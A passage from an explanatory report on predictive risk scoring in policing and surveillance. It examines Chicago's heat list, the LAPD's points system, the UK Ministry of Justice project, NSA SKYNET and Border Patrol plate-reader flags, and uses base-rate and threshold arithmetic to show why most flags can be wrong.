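PredPol's choice of crimes is a better defence. This kind of loop needs offences that go unrecorded unless an officer is nearby, and few murders go unrecorded for that reason. A map of recorded serious violence should therefore be much less sensitive to patrols than a map of drug arrests. But a list of people also needs the name of the person who committed each crime, and the police supply that name by making an arrest.

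### Chicago's first list

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander paid an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac write that McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on the Strategic Subject List, which the police called a "heat list".

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the model behind the list. Its first version predicted who would be *killed*, a label that depends much less on police discretion than an arrest does. Arrests still determined who was scored and how the features were calculated. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that the model scored only people with arrest records and used two features. One was the number of people arrested with the person being scored who were later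 killed. The other counted homicide victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of that person's fellow arrestees.

In March 2013 the department sent district commanders a list of 426 people. It called them "persons of interest" but gave the commanders little guidance on what to do with the names. In most districts, officers contacted these people more often, at their homes or when they noticed them on the street. Only one district ran a pilot in which the commander and a charity worker visited people to warn them of the danger and offer services.

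Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied whether being on the list changed what happened to people. The department wouldn't assign names at random, but many people with similar scores were not on the list, because each district was supposed to get its own top 20 and headquarters staff had added and removed people using their own intelligence. From 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, the researchers built a weighted comparison group that resembled the listed people in age, race, arrests and earlier police contact. The weighting left the equivalent of 273 people. Listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

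Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun before the list appeared. Listed people were 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with an officer and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

This last figure is based on nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. The researchers tested five outcomes, so one striking result is less surprising than it would be if they had tested only one. If the effect is real, the list might have led to more shootings, or it might have led police to arrest more of the people responsible. Saunders and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, partly because the department told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. They couldn't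 use the dates to confirm this because four of the nine arrests had no recorded date for the shooting.

If officers did use the list to look for suspects, that would distort the data for any later model that counts arrests for shootings as positive cases. Suppose a listed man and an unlisted man each shoot someone, and detectives check the list first. The listed man is more likely to be arrested, and so more likely to be counted as a correct prediction. This is a feedback loop that acts on individuals rather than districts. Nobody has measured how large it was in Chicago.

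#### How well did the first list predict?

Of the 426 people on the list, three (0.7%) became homicide victims within a year. That was about 233 times the rate for Chicago residents without a criminal record. But the city had 405 homicides that year, so the list contained fewer than 1% of the victims. Of all the victims, 85 (21%) had no criminal record. A model that scored only people with arrest records could not have listed them, however well it ranked the people it scored.

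The list looks more successful under a broader definition. That same year, 29 of the 426 people, or 6.8%, were either shot or arrested for a shooting. The developer later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. The better model may explain part of the increase, but the label was also broader and the follow-up period longer.

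### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the department's Strategic Subject List, which had given 399,412 people a score by July 2018. The department had gone through five versions of the list by then, and in January 2019 it replaced the list with a sixth model, which sorted people into risk tiers. The last two models both predicted whether someone would become a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim *or* the offender in a shooting.

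Combining the two can help because the same people are often at risk of both, and the model has more positive cases to train on. But an officer can't decide what to do from the combined score alone. Suppose one man has a 9% chance of being shot and a 1% chance of shooting someone, while another man's chances are the other way round. Ignoring any overlap, both have a 10% chance of becoming a party to violence, so a perfect model gives them the same score, even though the first needs protection and the second may need a very different kind of attention.

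The department used the scores to help select people for "custom notifications", visits that offered social services and warned of penalties. The scores could also count towards selection for a programme in which police and prosecutors sought tougher action against repeat offenders. Under the department's rules, someone who had received a custom notification could face harsher charges if arrested again. One of the model's features was whether a person had been shot. A man with an arrest record who was shot could therefore get a higher score, then a visit, and then harsher charges the next time police arrested him.

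The model scored everyone arrested in the previous four years for any offence, including driving offences, but it could not score a gunshot victim who had never been arrested. The department told the inspector general that this was because it gave arrested people a permanent identification number but had no equivalent for victims. This record-keeping practice therefore excluded some of the people the programme was meant to protect.

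The features included arrests regardless of how the case ended, so an arrest raised a person's score even if prosecutors dropped the charges or a jury acquitted. The inspector general objected that people could suffer consequences for offences that nobody had shown they committed, and recommended that future models treat arrests with and without convictions differently. The office took no position on whether arrests help to predict shootings. They may do so even without a conviction, since police can arrest the right person but lack the evidence to convict them.

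View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* cites a Chicago Sun-Times finding that 20 people with top scores had never been arrested for violence or gun offences. Given the label, this isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model might have predicted that they would be victims. The newsletter also cites a South Side Weekly report that a second step adjusted people's scores according to their associates. The inspector general's list of features for the fifth version doesn't include this step, and the office says that version no longer used links to other arrestees. Police officers could see the scores on their car computers during a stop, but they had to open another tab to see the reasons.

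#### Old scores and untested versions

The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. A forecast for the 18 months after August 2016 ran out in February 2018, but officers could still see it eleven months later. During the gap, people arrested for the first time received no score, and people with no new arrests kept their old ones. The inspector general also found records that listed criminal activity after a person's date of death, or more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected a small share of the scores.

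Officers had little help interpreting the scores. The only training material for commanders described the third version. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. It had no independent findings about that version, although it could reasonably argue that RAND's findings no longer described its model. By then it had extended the scores from a few hundred people to hundreds of thousands. The department closed the programme in November 2019. It had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models and had never obtained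 the algorithm from the university.

### Los Angeles and its points system

The Los Angeles police used a simpler method. Their Chronic Offender Program, part of Operation LASER, gave people points according to a written formula. No model learned the weights from past cases, so there was no training label. The formula reflected the department's view of who was dangerous. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the rules.

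At first, a person received five points each for belonging to a gang, being on parole or probation, having a past arrest with a handgun, and having any violent crime on record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. In 2017 the department changed two of these rules to give five points for *each* violent-crime arrest and five for *each* incident involving a gun in the previous two years.

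The change could reverse the order of two people. A gang member on parole with an old handgun arrest, an old violent offence and three recent contacts would have scored 23 points under the original rules and 13 under the new ones. A man with three violent-crime arrests in the past two years and nothing else would have gone from 5 points to 15. The new rules arguably came closer to the programme's aim of finding people who were currently violent, but they made the total depend more heavily on how often police had recently arrested someone.

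Giving a point for police contacts could create a loop, because people on the list would have more contacts with police and so get more points. Department staff told the inspector general that a "quality" contact was one where the officer's notes showed that a gun was involved, which would limit the loop. But the written instructions didn't define "quality" contact, "violent crime" or "used a gun", or explain what to do with arrests that led to no conviction.

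Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points, but many areas departed from this rule. The inspector general's staff visited eight areas and found that five selected people through informal referrals from officers, two did not use the points at all, and three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. The inspector general thought some areas had sensible local reasons for departing from the rule, but it meant that the same record could put someone on the list in one area and not in another.

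The database held 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018. Of these, 112 had zero points. The office could see a breakdown of points for only 255 people, and 44% of those had one violent-crime arrest or none. About half had no arrests for gun crimes. A person can be dangerous without a long arrest record, and an experienced detective may know something that the formula misses. But if a referral doesn't document its reasons, an auditor can't tell such knowledge from a hunch.

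To check the racial make-up of the list, the inspector general compared it with arrests for serious violent crime. The two were similar. Black people made up 31% of active listed people and 34% of those arrested, while Hispanic people made up 53% and 49%. This comparison can show whether the selection process added a further imbalance to the arrest data, but not whether the arrests reflect who commits violence. Chicago's inspector general likewise observed that the people with scores there resembled the people police arrested, because everyone with a recent arrest was scored.

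The effect on people's lives was also hard to measure. Almost 30% of those in the database had no recorded follow-up. About 70% of the recorded parole checks and other attempts to find someone failed. The log contained many arrests and stops, but the inspector general usually couldn't tell whether the list had led to them. The approved bulletin included a warning that being on the list was no reason to detain anyone, but one area's bulletins instructed officers to stop the person named, and later versions instructed them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

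### Prediction about individuals in 2025 and 2026

Interest in the idea continued after these programmes closed. In R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), Jillian Snider argues that crime is concentrated among a small share of people as well as in particular places, so forecasts could help police use scarce resources well. She finds that some applications have had mixed results, and says the promise of these tools depends on agencies confirming that they work. Chicago's experience suggests that agencies need to test each new version, and to examine what officers do with the names as well as how accurately the model ranks them.

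In the UK, the argument has centred on research by the Ministry of Justice. Probation staff in England and Wales already use a score for the risk that someone will commit a seriously harmful offence within two years. In 2021 the then prime minister asked the ministry whether sharing more data between police and probation could improve such assessments. The work that followed became known as the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment", according to an April 2025 Guardian article reproduced in Statewatch's *Media coverage*.

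Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents about the project and called for the ministry to stop it. According to the group, Greater Manchester Police agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry expected information about mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to have "significant predictive power". Statewatch argues that a model built on police data will reproduce the racial and class bias in those data. It also cites earlier government research that found existing reoffending scores were less accurate for Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones.

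The ministry had answered some of these concerns in its response to a *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023). It said the work was for research only, it would not use the assessments on individuals, and it had no plans to give the predictions to police for operational use. The study covered people who had at least one conviction before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment, and the ministry said it had acquired police data only for this group. Statewatch notes that the documents also refer to "future operationalisation". This is consistent with the ministry's response if it meant to test the method first and decide later whether to use it, but a statement about current plans offers limited reassurance about that decision.

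The accounts of whose data the police shared are harder to reconcile. A convicted person can also appear in police files as a victim or witness, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the limit to convicted people differs from Chicago's approach, where one arrest was enough to receive a score. But if the police data record that a convicted person was a suspect in another case, the model can still use that as a feature, even if no court ever considered the allegation.

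In December 2025 the ministry published *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a report on whether new algorithms or additional data from prisons, probation and police could improve prediction. According to the ministry's summary, the work concentrates on serious violence that is not sexual. This category is broader than homicide and gives a model more cases to learn from, but homicide is the crime for which police records are most complete. In the American data, police made an arrest in about 70% of murders, with little difference by race, while the racial difference in arrest rates for serious assaults was 18 percentage points. Those figures may not apply to England and Wales, but anyone modelling serious violence there also needs to check whether the people missing from the records resemble the people in them.

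## Why can most flags be wrong even when the error rate is low?

Homicide records are fairly complete, but homicide is rare, so a model that predicts it can still flag mostly the wrong people. Only three of the 426 people on Chicago's first list became homicide victims within a year, although this outcome was the model's label. When positives are rare, a small error rate among the many negatives can produce more false flags than there are positives.

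### Precision from three numbers

Call the base rate *b*, the miss rate *m* and the false positive rate *f*, and pick someone at random from the scored population. The chance that this person is positive and gets a flag is *b*(1 − *m*). The chance that they are negative and get a flag anyway is (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

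Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability, turns the chance that a positive or negative person is flagged into the chance that a flagged person is positive. People can easily confuse the two and read a 5% false positive rate as meaning that 5% of flagged people are negative.

The table gives the precision of a system that catches 80% of positives, at three false positive rates.

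| Base rate | Precision if *f* is 5% | Precision if *f* is 1% | Precision if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

In the first column, the same model goes from being right in about two of every three flags to one in 6,250. As a rule of thumb, half the flags are wrong when the false positive rate equals the base rate multiplied by the share of positives caught. If the target is found in one person in 1,000, this system would need a false positive rate of about 0.08% for half its flags to be right.

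Catching more of the positives raises precision much less than reducing false positives does. With a base rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 5%, catching every positive would raise precision from 1.6% to 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 3.1%.

The table holds the error rates fixed while the base rate changes, but in real populations the error rates rarely stay exactly the same. For example, an operator can raise the base rate by scoring only people who already look suspicious. The innocent people in that group also look suspicious, so the system will probably flag a larger share of them than of innocent people in general.

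Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*, discussed a questionnaire for finding army recruits who would adjust badly to service. It caught 55% of them and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. If 5% of 10,000 recruits would adjust badly, the questionnaire flags 2,080 recruits, of whom only 275 (13%) would do so. An army that accepted everyone would be right about 95% of the recruits, compared with 80% if it followed the questionnaire. Meehl and Rosen complained that studies of psychological tests almost never reported base rates, so readers could not judge whether a test would help them.

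### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of whether lie detectors can find spies among government employees. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and one test with two possible thresholds for failing.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Other employees who fail | Precision | Spies who pass |
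|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 8 |

At the first threshold, about 200 loyal employees come under suspicion for each spy caught. At the second, only 0.4% of loyal employees fail, but those who do still outnumber the spies who fail by about 20 to one, and eight of the ten spies pass. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a spy than to suspect a loyal employee, a trade-off that the next section turns into a rule. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees, but accepted that the prospect of a test might deter some people or lead them to confess.

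### SKYNET and the search for couriers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was looking for a much rarer target when it tried to identify al-Qaeda's couriers from their mobile phone use. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's June 2012 slides on the experiment, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

The analysts began with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to find similar phones among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan. They compared the phones using 80 features of how each phone moved and how its owner used it. They did not consider who had called the couriers, because they wanted to find different people with similar habits.

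As negative examples, the analysts drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This assumption is reasonable because couriers are so rare. Even if 5,500 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would include only about ten. Any courier the model flagged in that sample would count as a false alarm, so the assumption makes the model look slightly worse than it is.

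The first method compared each phone with the average of the known couriers. It did much worse when tested against phones that had stayed in the region, like those the NSA wanted to search. With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the random phones, while guessing would have flagged 50%.

The analysts then tried a *random forest*, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They hid one courier at a time, trained the model to tell the remaining couriers from other phone users, and tested whether it could find the hidden one. At a miss rate of 50%, the false alarm rate fell to 0.18%. After they added more "courier" numbers to the training data, the rate fell further, to 0.008%.

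Applied to 55 million phones, these rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, so the table gives precision for three guesses at the number.

| Couriers among the 55 million phones | Couriers caught | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

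Even at the lower rate, most flags would be wrong unless Pakistan had about 8,800 couriers of this kind.

Both error rates are also rough estimates. The false-alarm rate of 0.008% is eight phones in a sample of 100,000. Chance alone could easily have produced four or fifteen, so the number of false alarms for the whole country might be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers. If the model missed three of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 82%.

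#### Where the extra couriers came from

To get more training data, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the phone numbers from the reports that used it. They kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A report that mentions a courier can also contain the numbers of relatives, drivers or people an analyst has ruled out, so some of the new positives may not have belonged to couriers. The analysts had chosen the numbers partly by travel, which the model also used as evidence.

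This may make the 0.008% false alarm rate look better than it should, depending on which phones were used to test the model. The slides don't specify them. If the analysts still tested the model only on the original seven couriers, leaving each out of training in turn, the selection would affect only what the model learned. The lower false alarm rate would then be a real improvement at finding people like those seven.

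If the new numbers also served as test cases, the result is partly circular. Suppose half of all couriers travel in unusual ways, and the model catches 80% of them but only 10% of couriers who stay near home. It then catches 45% of couriers overall, but a test on only those who travel in unusual ways would give a catch rate of 80%.

A second measure in the slides moved the other way. The *mean reciprocal rank* is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, so a higher value is better. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 after the analysts added the new numbers. The false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the position of the middle-ranked hidden courier, while the mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the few hidden couriers near the top. Both results can therefore be correct, but it would be too strong to claim that the extra data improved the model on every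 measure.

The analysts also counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones the agency had already "tasked", or selected for surveillance. They found 21, compared with five before they added the new numbers and an expected 0.64 in a random selection, and took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The model clearly ranked phones that interested the NSA far above average. But tasking is a decision by the agency, much as an arrest is a decision by the police, and it doesn't confirm that someone is a courier. Some of the 21 may also have been among the numbers used to train the model, since nothing in the slides indicates that the analysts removed those before the count.

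One high-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting often took him to conflict areas. His phone ranked first among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. A journalist who meets militants may travel much as their couriers do, and more precise records of his movements would not reveal the difference. The slide also listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. If the analysts had checked the flag against the agency's own files, they might therefore have counted it as correct.

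#### Patrick Ball's criticism and the reply

Patrick Ball, director of research at HRDAG, objected to how the NSA tested the model. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the agency had very few known terrorists to work with, and that its assessment would be worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. He later told SC Magazine that random forests were a good method, but that the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

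His point about shared records doesn't seem to apply to the original couriers, since the analysts left each one out of the training data before testing, but it may apply to the random phones. If the analysts had trained the model on some of the same phones, labelled "innocent", it would tend to give those phones low scores in the test, and the false alarm rate for new phones would be higher than reported. It's unclear from the slides whether the analysts used separate random phones for training and testing. His complaint about the amount of data holds either way, because seven people are too few to give a reliable miss rate with any method of testing.

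Others questioned whether the NSA had used the results to choose whom to kill. The slides describe a ranking experiment with "preliminary" findings, not a list of people attacked. The agency did not need to act on every phone above the 50% threshold. It could have had analysts compare the top 100 or 500 with other intelligence, in which case the figures of 99,000 and 4,400 describe a list that may never have existed. A ranking can be useful for this even if most of the people near the top are innocent.

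Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* likewise says that SKYNET probably did not select targets alone, and that analysts and commanders more likely used such tools as one source among several. It adds that doubt is still a problem in that case, because it matters how much weight they give the result. Belonging to a suspect network, which is roughly what such a program looks for, is also not enough to make someone a lawful target under the laws of war.

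Judging by the slides alone, the reply is persuasive, because they are not evidence that 4,400 innocent people were in danger. But they also give no reason to think that a flag on its own was reliable, so the safety of the people flagged depended on checks that the agency hasn't described.

### When screening for something rare works

When most of a system's flags are wrong, a second test can remove many of the errors. Among 100,000 people with a base rate of 0.1%, the system from the first table with a 5% false positive rate flags 80 of the 100 positives and 4,995 other people. If all 5,075 then take a second test that misses 10% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives, 72 positives and about 50 negatives remain flagged, so precision rises from 1.6% to 59%. Precision rises this much because the base rate among people taking the second test is 16 times higher than in the original group.

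Retesting flagged people works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If it relies on the same data and wrongly confirms half of the false positives, about 2,500 innocent people remain flagged and precision is below 3%. An analyst who checks a SKYNET flag by looking at the phone's travel history is running a second test on the same data.

Breast cancer screening meets the conditions much better. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists read half the women's mammograms with the help of AI. The system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. For the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with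 AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.

Most of the alarms were still false. According to the trial's earlier detection results, which Hernström and colleagues published in 2025, radiologists using AI called back 1,110 of 53,043 women for further tests, and 338 of those had cancer, a precision of 30%. The false positive rate was about 1.5%, eight times the higher of the two SKYNET rates. Unless couriers were very numerous, the trial's precision was still far higher than SKYNET's could have been, because the trial had a higher base rate, with cancer in about 0.8% of the women.

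A woman who gets a false alarm has more images taken and perhaps a needle biopsy, which usually show whether she has cancer. She may spend an anxious week or more waiting, and a biopsy is unpleasant, but doctors don't start treating her for cancer based on the first flag alone. The further tests provide new views of the tissue or a sample of it, so they can correct mistakes in the original reading.

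Follow-up also reveals the cancers that screening missed. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group between one screening and the next, a 12% difference that could be due to chance. Some of these tumours may have grown after the mammogram, so they were not necessarily all radiologists' mistakes, but the programme can use the count to measure its miss rate and try to reduce it.

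Even this label is imperfect, because screening finds some slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient, and these count as correct detections in the trial. A woman treated for such a cancer may be worse off than a woman who had a false alarm.

How many wrong flags are tolerable depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a scan, it may be acceptable for 70% of flags to be wrong. If it leads to an air strike, as reports describe for the Israeli army's Lavender system, nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

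### Drivers flagged by their travel patterns

The US Border Patrol uses a network of cameras and an algorithm to pick out drivers who might be smuggling drugs or people. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes the system using thousands of pages of records and interviews with eight former officials. Cameras read the number plates of passing vehicles. The algorithm uses each vehicle's origin, destination and route to flag unusual patterns for an agent to inspect. The agent may then ask local police to stop the driver. Short trips to the border region, rental cars and back roads can all count as suspicious, but the reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

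Police can also use plate readers to look for particular vehicles, such as stolen cars. Greenwood (2026) describes this use as legitimate in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*. A match with a list of stolen plates is direct evidence about one car, whereas a travel pattern is only weak evidence of smuggling, and the Border Patrol checks the patterns of millions of drivers, nearly all of whom are presumably not smuggling anything.

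Some Border Patrol units also look at people's finances. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. According to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, the agency won't explain how it got the data.

The public has none of the numbers needed to calculate precision.

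| | Swedish trial, AI group | SKYNET experiment | Border Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored population | 53,043 women | About 55 million phones | Millions of drivers, exact number undisclosed |
| Base rate | 0.8% | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| Miss rate | About 20% | 50%, based on seven couriers | Undisclosed |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 0.18%, later 0.008% | Undisclosed |
| Number of flags | 1,110 | No operational list published | Undisclosed |
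| Precision | 30% | Unknown | Undisclosed |

The little available evidence conflicts. A former agent who worked on the programme in California told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. In Texas, a Bexar County deputy named Joel Babb stopped a driver, Alek Schott, at the Border Patrol's request and found nothing in his car. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," Babb said. Schott's lawyers took this roadside remark to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing, but it was not a count.

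The precision formula gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate each claim would require. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 carries contraband and the system catches half of those. To be right 85% of the time, it could wrongly flag only one innocent vehicle in about 113,000, about a ninth of the best false positive rate in the SKYNET slides. To be right one time in ten, it could wrongly flag one in about 2,200. Being right 85% of the time seems implausible for an algorithm that scans all traffic, but more plausible for an experienced agent who considers only vehicles that left the highway just before a checkpoint. If a tenth of those vehicles carried contraband and the agent caught half of them, the agent could reach 85% with a false positive rate of about 1%. Both former officials may therefore have described their own work accurately.

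Local search records don't show the precision of the flags, which would require a count of every vehicle flagged, including those that police stopped and let go. Hoodline's *I-35 Bust Bonanza Between Dallas and Austin Raises Eyebrows* (2026) summarises a Houston Chronicle analysis in which several Texas agencies, apparently including Bexar County's, reported finding contraband in about two-thirds to three-quarters of their vehicle searches over five years. Academics and civil liberties groups doubted the figures. Even if the figures are right, they cover searches of all kinds, not just those that followed a flag, and officers usually search a car only after something at the roadside has added to their suspicion.

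#### Is a traffic stop a good second test?

A search takes the police little effort and can show fairly reliably whether a car contains drugs. But the consequences for an innocent driver can be much worse than those of a second mammogram. Deputies kept Schott at the roadside for more than an hour. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo drove for a small company that delivers families' belongings to Mexico. Police in Kingsville, Texas, found no contraband in his truck but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the cash came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money and the truck. The company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

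In that case the second test also produced a false positive, because the officer treated cash as evidence of a crime. The same travel that prompted the stop could make the cash look more suspicious. Stanley (2026) describes a similar problem in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*. An officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip to Florida in 2025. The officer, who told her he was with the FBI, doubted that she had been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her car there. He had taken a gap in camera coverage as a sign that she was lying, and she convinced him with a leaflet from a whiskey museum. Stanley thinks the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol programme.

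It is also unclear what the Border Patrol would count as a correct flag. Cox describes how the Montana Highway Patrol stopped Kyle Olson in May 2026 after a tip based partly on his financial activity. Olson worked on a licensed cannabis farm in California and was taking cannabis home to Wisconsin. The authorities charged him with driving under the influence and later, he said, with possession with intent to distribute. The flag was correct if the target outcome is any illegal cargo, but the case as reported doesn't support the flag if the target is smuggling across the border. Counting every drug find as a success would raise the reported precision, just as the wider definition of fraud did in the earlier example.

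#### Why the errors stay hidden

Officers call these encounters "whisper stops" because they tell the driver about a traffic violation and conceal the federal tip. Babb testified that in his reports he described such tips with the phrase "subsequent to prior knowledge", which doesn't reveal who sent them. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid disclosing details of its hidden cameras.

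An innocent driver who receives a warning about lane discipline has no reason to complain about an algorithm. Laperruque (2026) points out in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that, in the known cases, the real reason for the stop came out only because drivers asked questions or went to court. These cases are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often the flags are wrong. Drivers with nothing to hide may be more willing to sue or talk to reporters, while the agency has reason to publicise its seizures. Misses are even harder to count, because smugglers who are never stopped are not recorded as smugglers.

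Schott sued, and in September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for running an unconstitutional scheme of traffic stops, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), a statement from the Institute for Justice, which represented him. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that he had not committed the stated traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict concerned the county's conduct and didn't establish how accurate the Border Patrol's flags are.

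The agency says that a strict policy framework governs its plate readers and that it withholds operational details for national security reasons. In Texas it argued that releasing records would help people avoid detection. That is a fair reason to keep camera locations and the exact definition of a suspicious route secret, but a much weaker one for withholding yearly totals of vehicles flagged, drivers stopped and searches that found nothing. Those totals would let outsiders estimate precision without helping smugglers avoid detection.

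## How is the threshold set, and who sets it?

The Border Patrol hasn't disclosed how unusual a journey must be before its algorithm flags the driver. But someone chose that threshold, and it affects how many innocent drivers police stop and how many smugglers they miss. An operator can set a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, how many flags its staff can follow up, or how many names it wants.

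### The cost rule

Suppose a person's score is a well-calibrated probability *p* of being positive. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the operator flags this person, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false positive, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is better when the first number is smaller than the second, which is the case when

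*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, it is about 91%. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so nobody has to assign a dollar value to a missed cancer or a night in jail.

The harm from each error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the right decision about the same person. A miss therefore counts only for the harm a flag would have prevented. If an investigator's visit prevents the harm in half of the true cases, a miss that looked ten times as bad as a false positive is only five times as bad, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%.

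The rule also works in reverse. Setting a threshold of *t* implies that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. An operator who flags everyone above 1% is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as bad, even if they have never discussed how bad each error is.

When scores aren't probabilities, comparing two thresholds gives similar information. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, the lenient threshold caught six more spies than the strict one, with about 260 extra false alarms for each. The lenient threshold is therefore better only if missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad as suspecting a loyal employee. Its average of 200 false alarms per spy caught understates the number added for each extra spy, because lowering a threshold flags people who look less and less suspicious.

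#### Why the rule fails with a proxy label

The rule requires the probability of the target outcome, but most systems estimate the probability of something else. In Pierce County, 8.3% of released defendants were arrested again for violence, but 29.3% were arrested again for any offense. A judge might think releasing someone who then commits violence is ten times as bad as jailing someone who wouldn't have. Applying the resulting 9% threshold to the probability of *any* arrest would probably flag most defendants, including many who are unlikely to hurt anyone.

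Choosing a different single threshold doesn't help if the gap between label and target varies between groups. In the earlier example, the records captured 90% of the true positives in Anna's group and 50% in Beth's. A score of 9% then means a true risk of 10% for Anna's group and 18% for Beth's. The operator believes it is treating every miss as ten times as bad as a false positive, but its threshold treats a miss in Beth's group as only 4.5 times as bad. To apply the intended ratio to both groups, it would need a threshold of 8.2% for Anna's group and 4.5% for Beth's. To calculate these, it would have to know the recording rates, which it can't learn from its own data.

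### Thresholds set by staffing or quota

An operator can set a threshold without discussing the harm done by false flags and missed cases. With a *capacity threshold*, it counts how many cases its staff can handle and flags that many people from the top of the ranking. A *quota* also fixes the number of flags, but bases it on how many people the operator wants to find.

Suppose a welfare office scores 14,500 people. The true risk of serious fraud is 40% for 500 of them, 20% for 1,000, 10% for 3,000 and 5% for the other 10,000. Suppose also that a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, so each false positive adds one point to the total in the last column and each miss adds ten.

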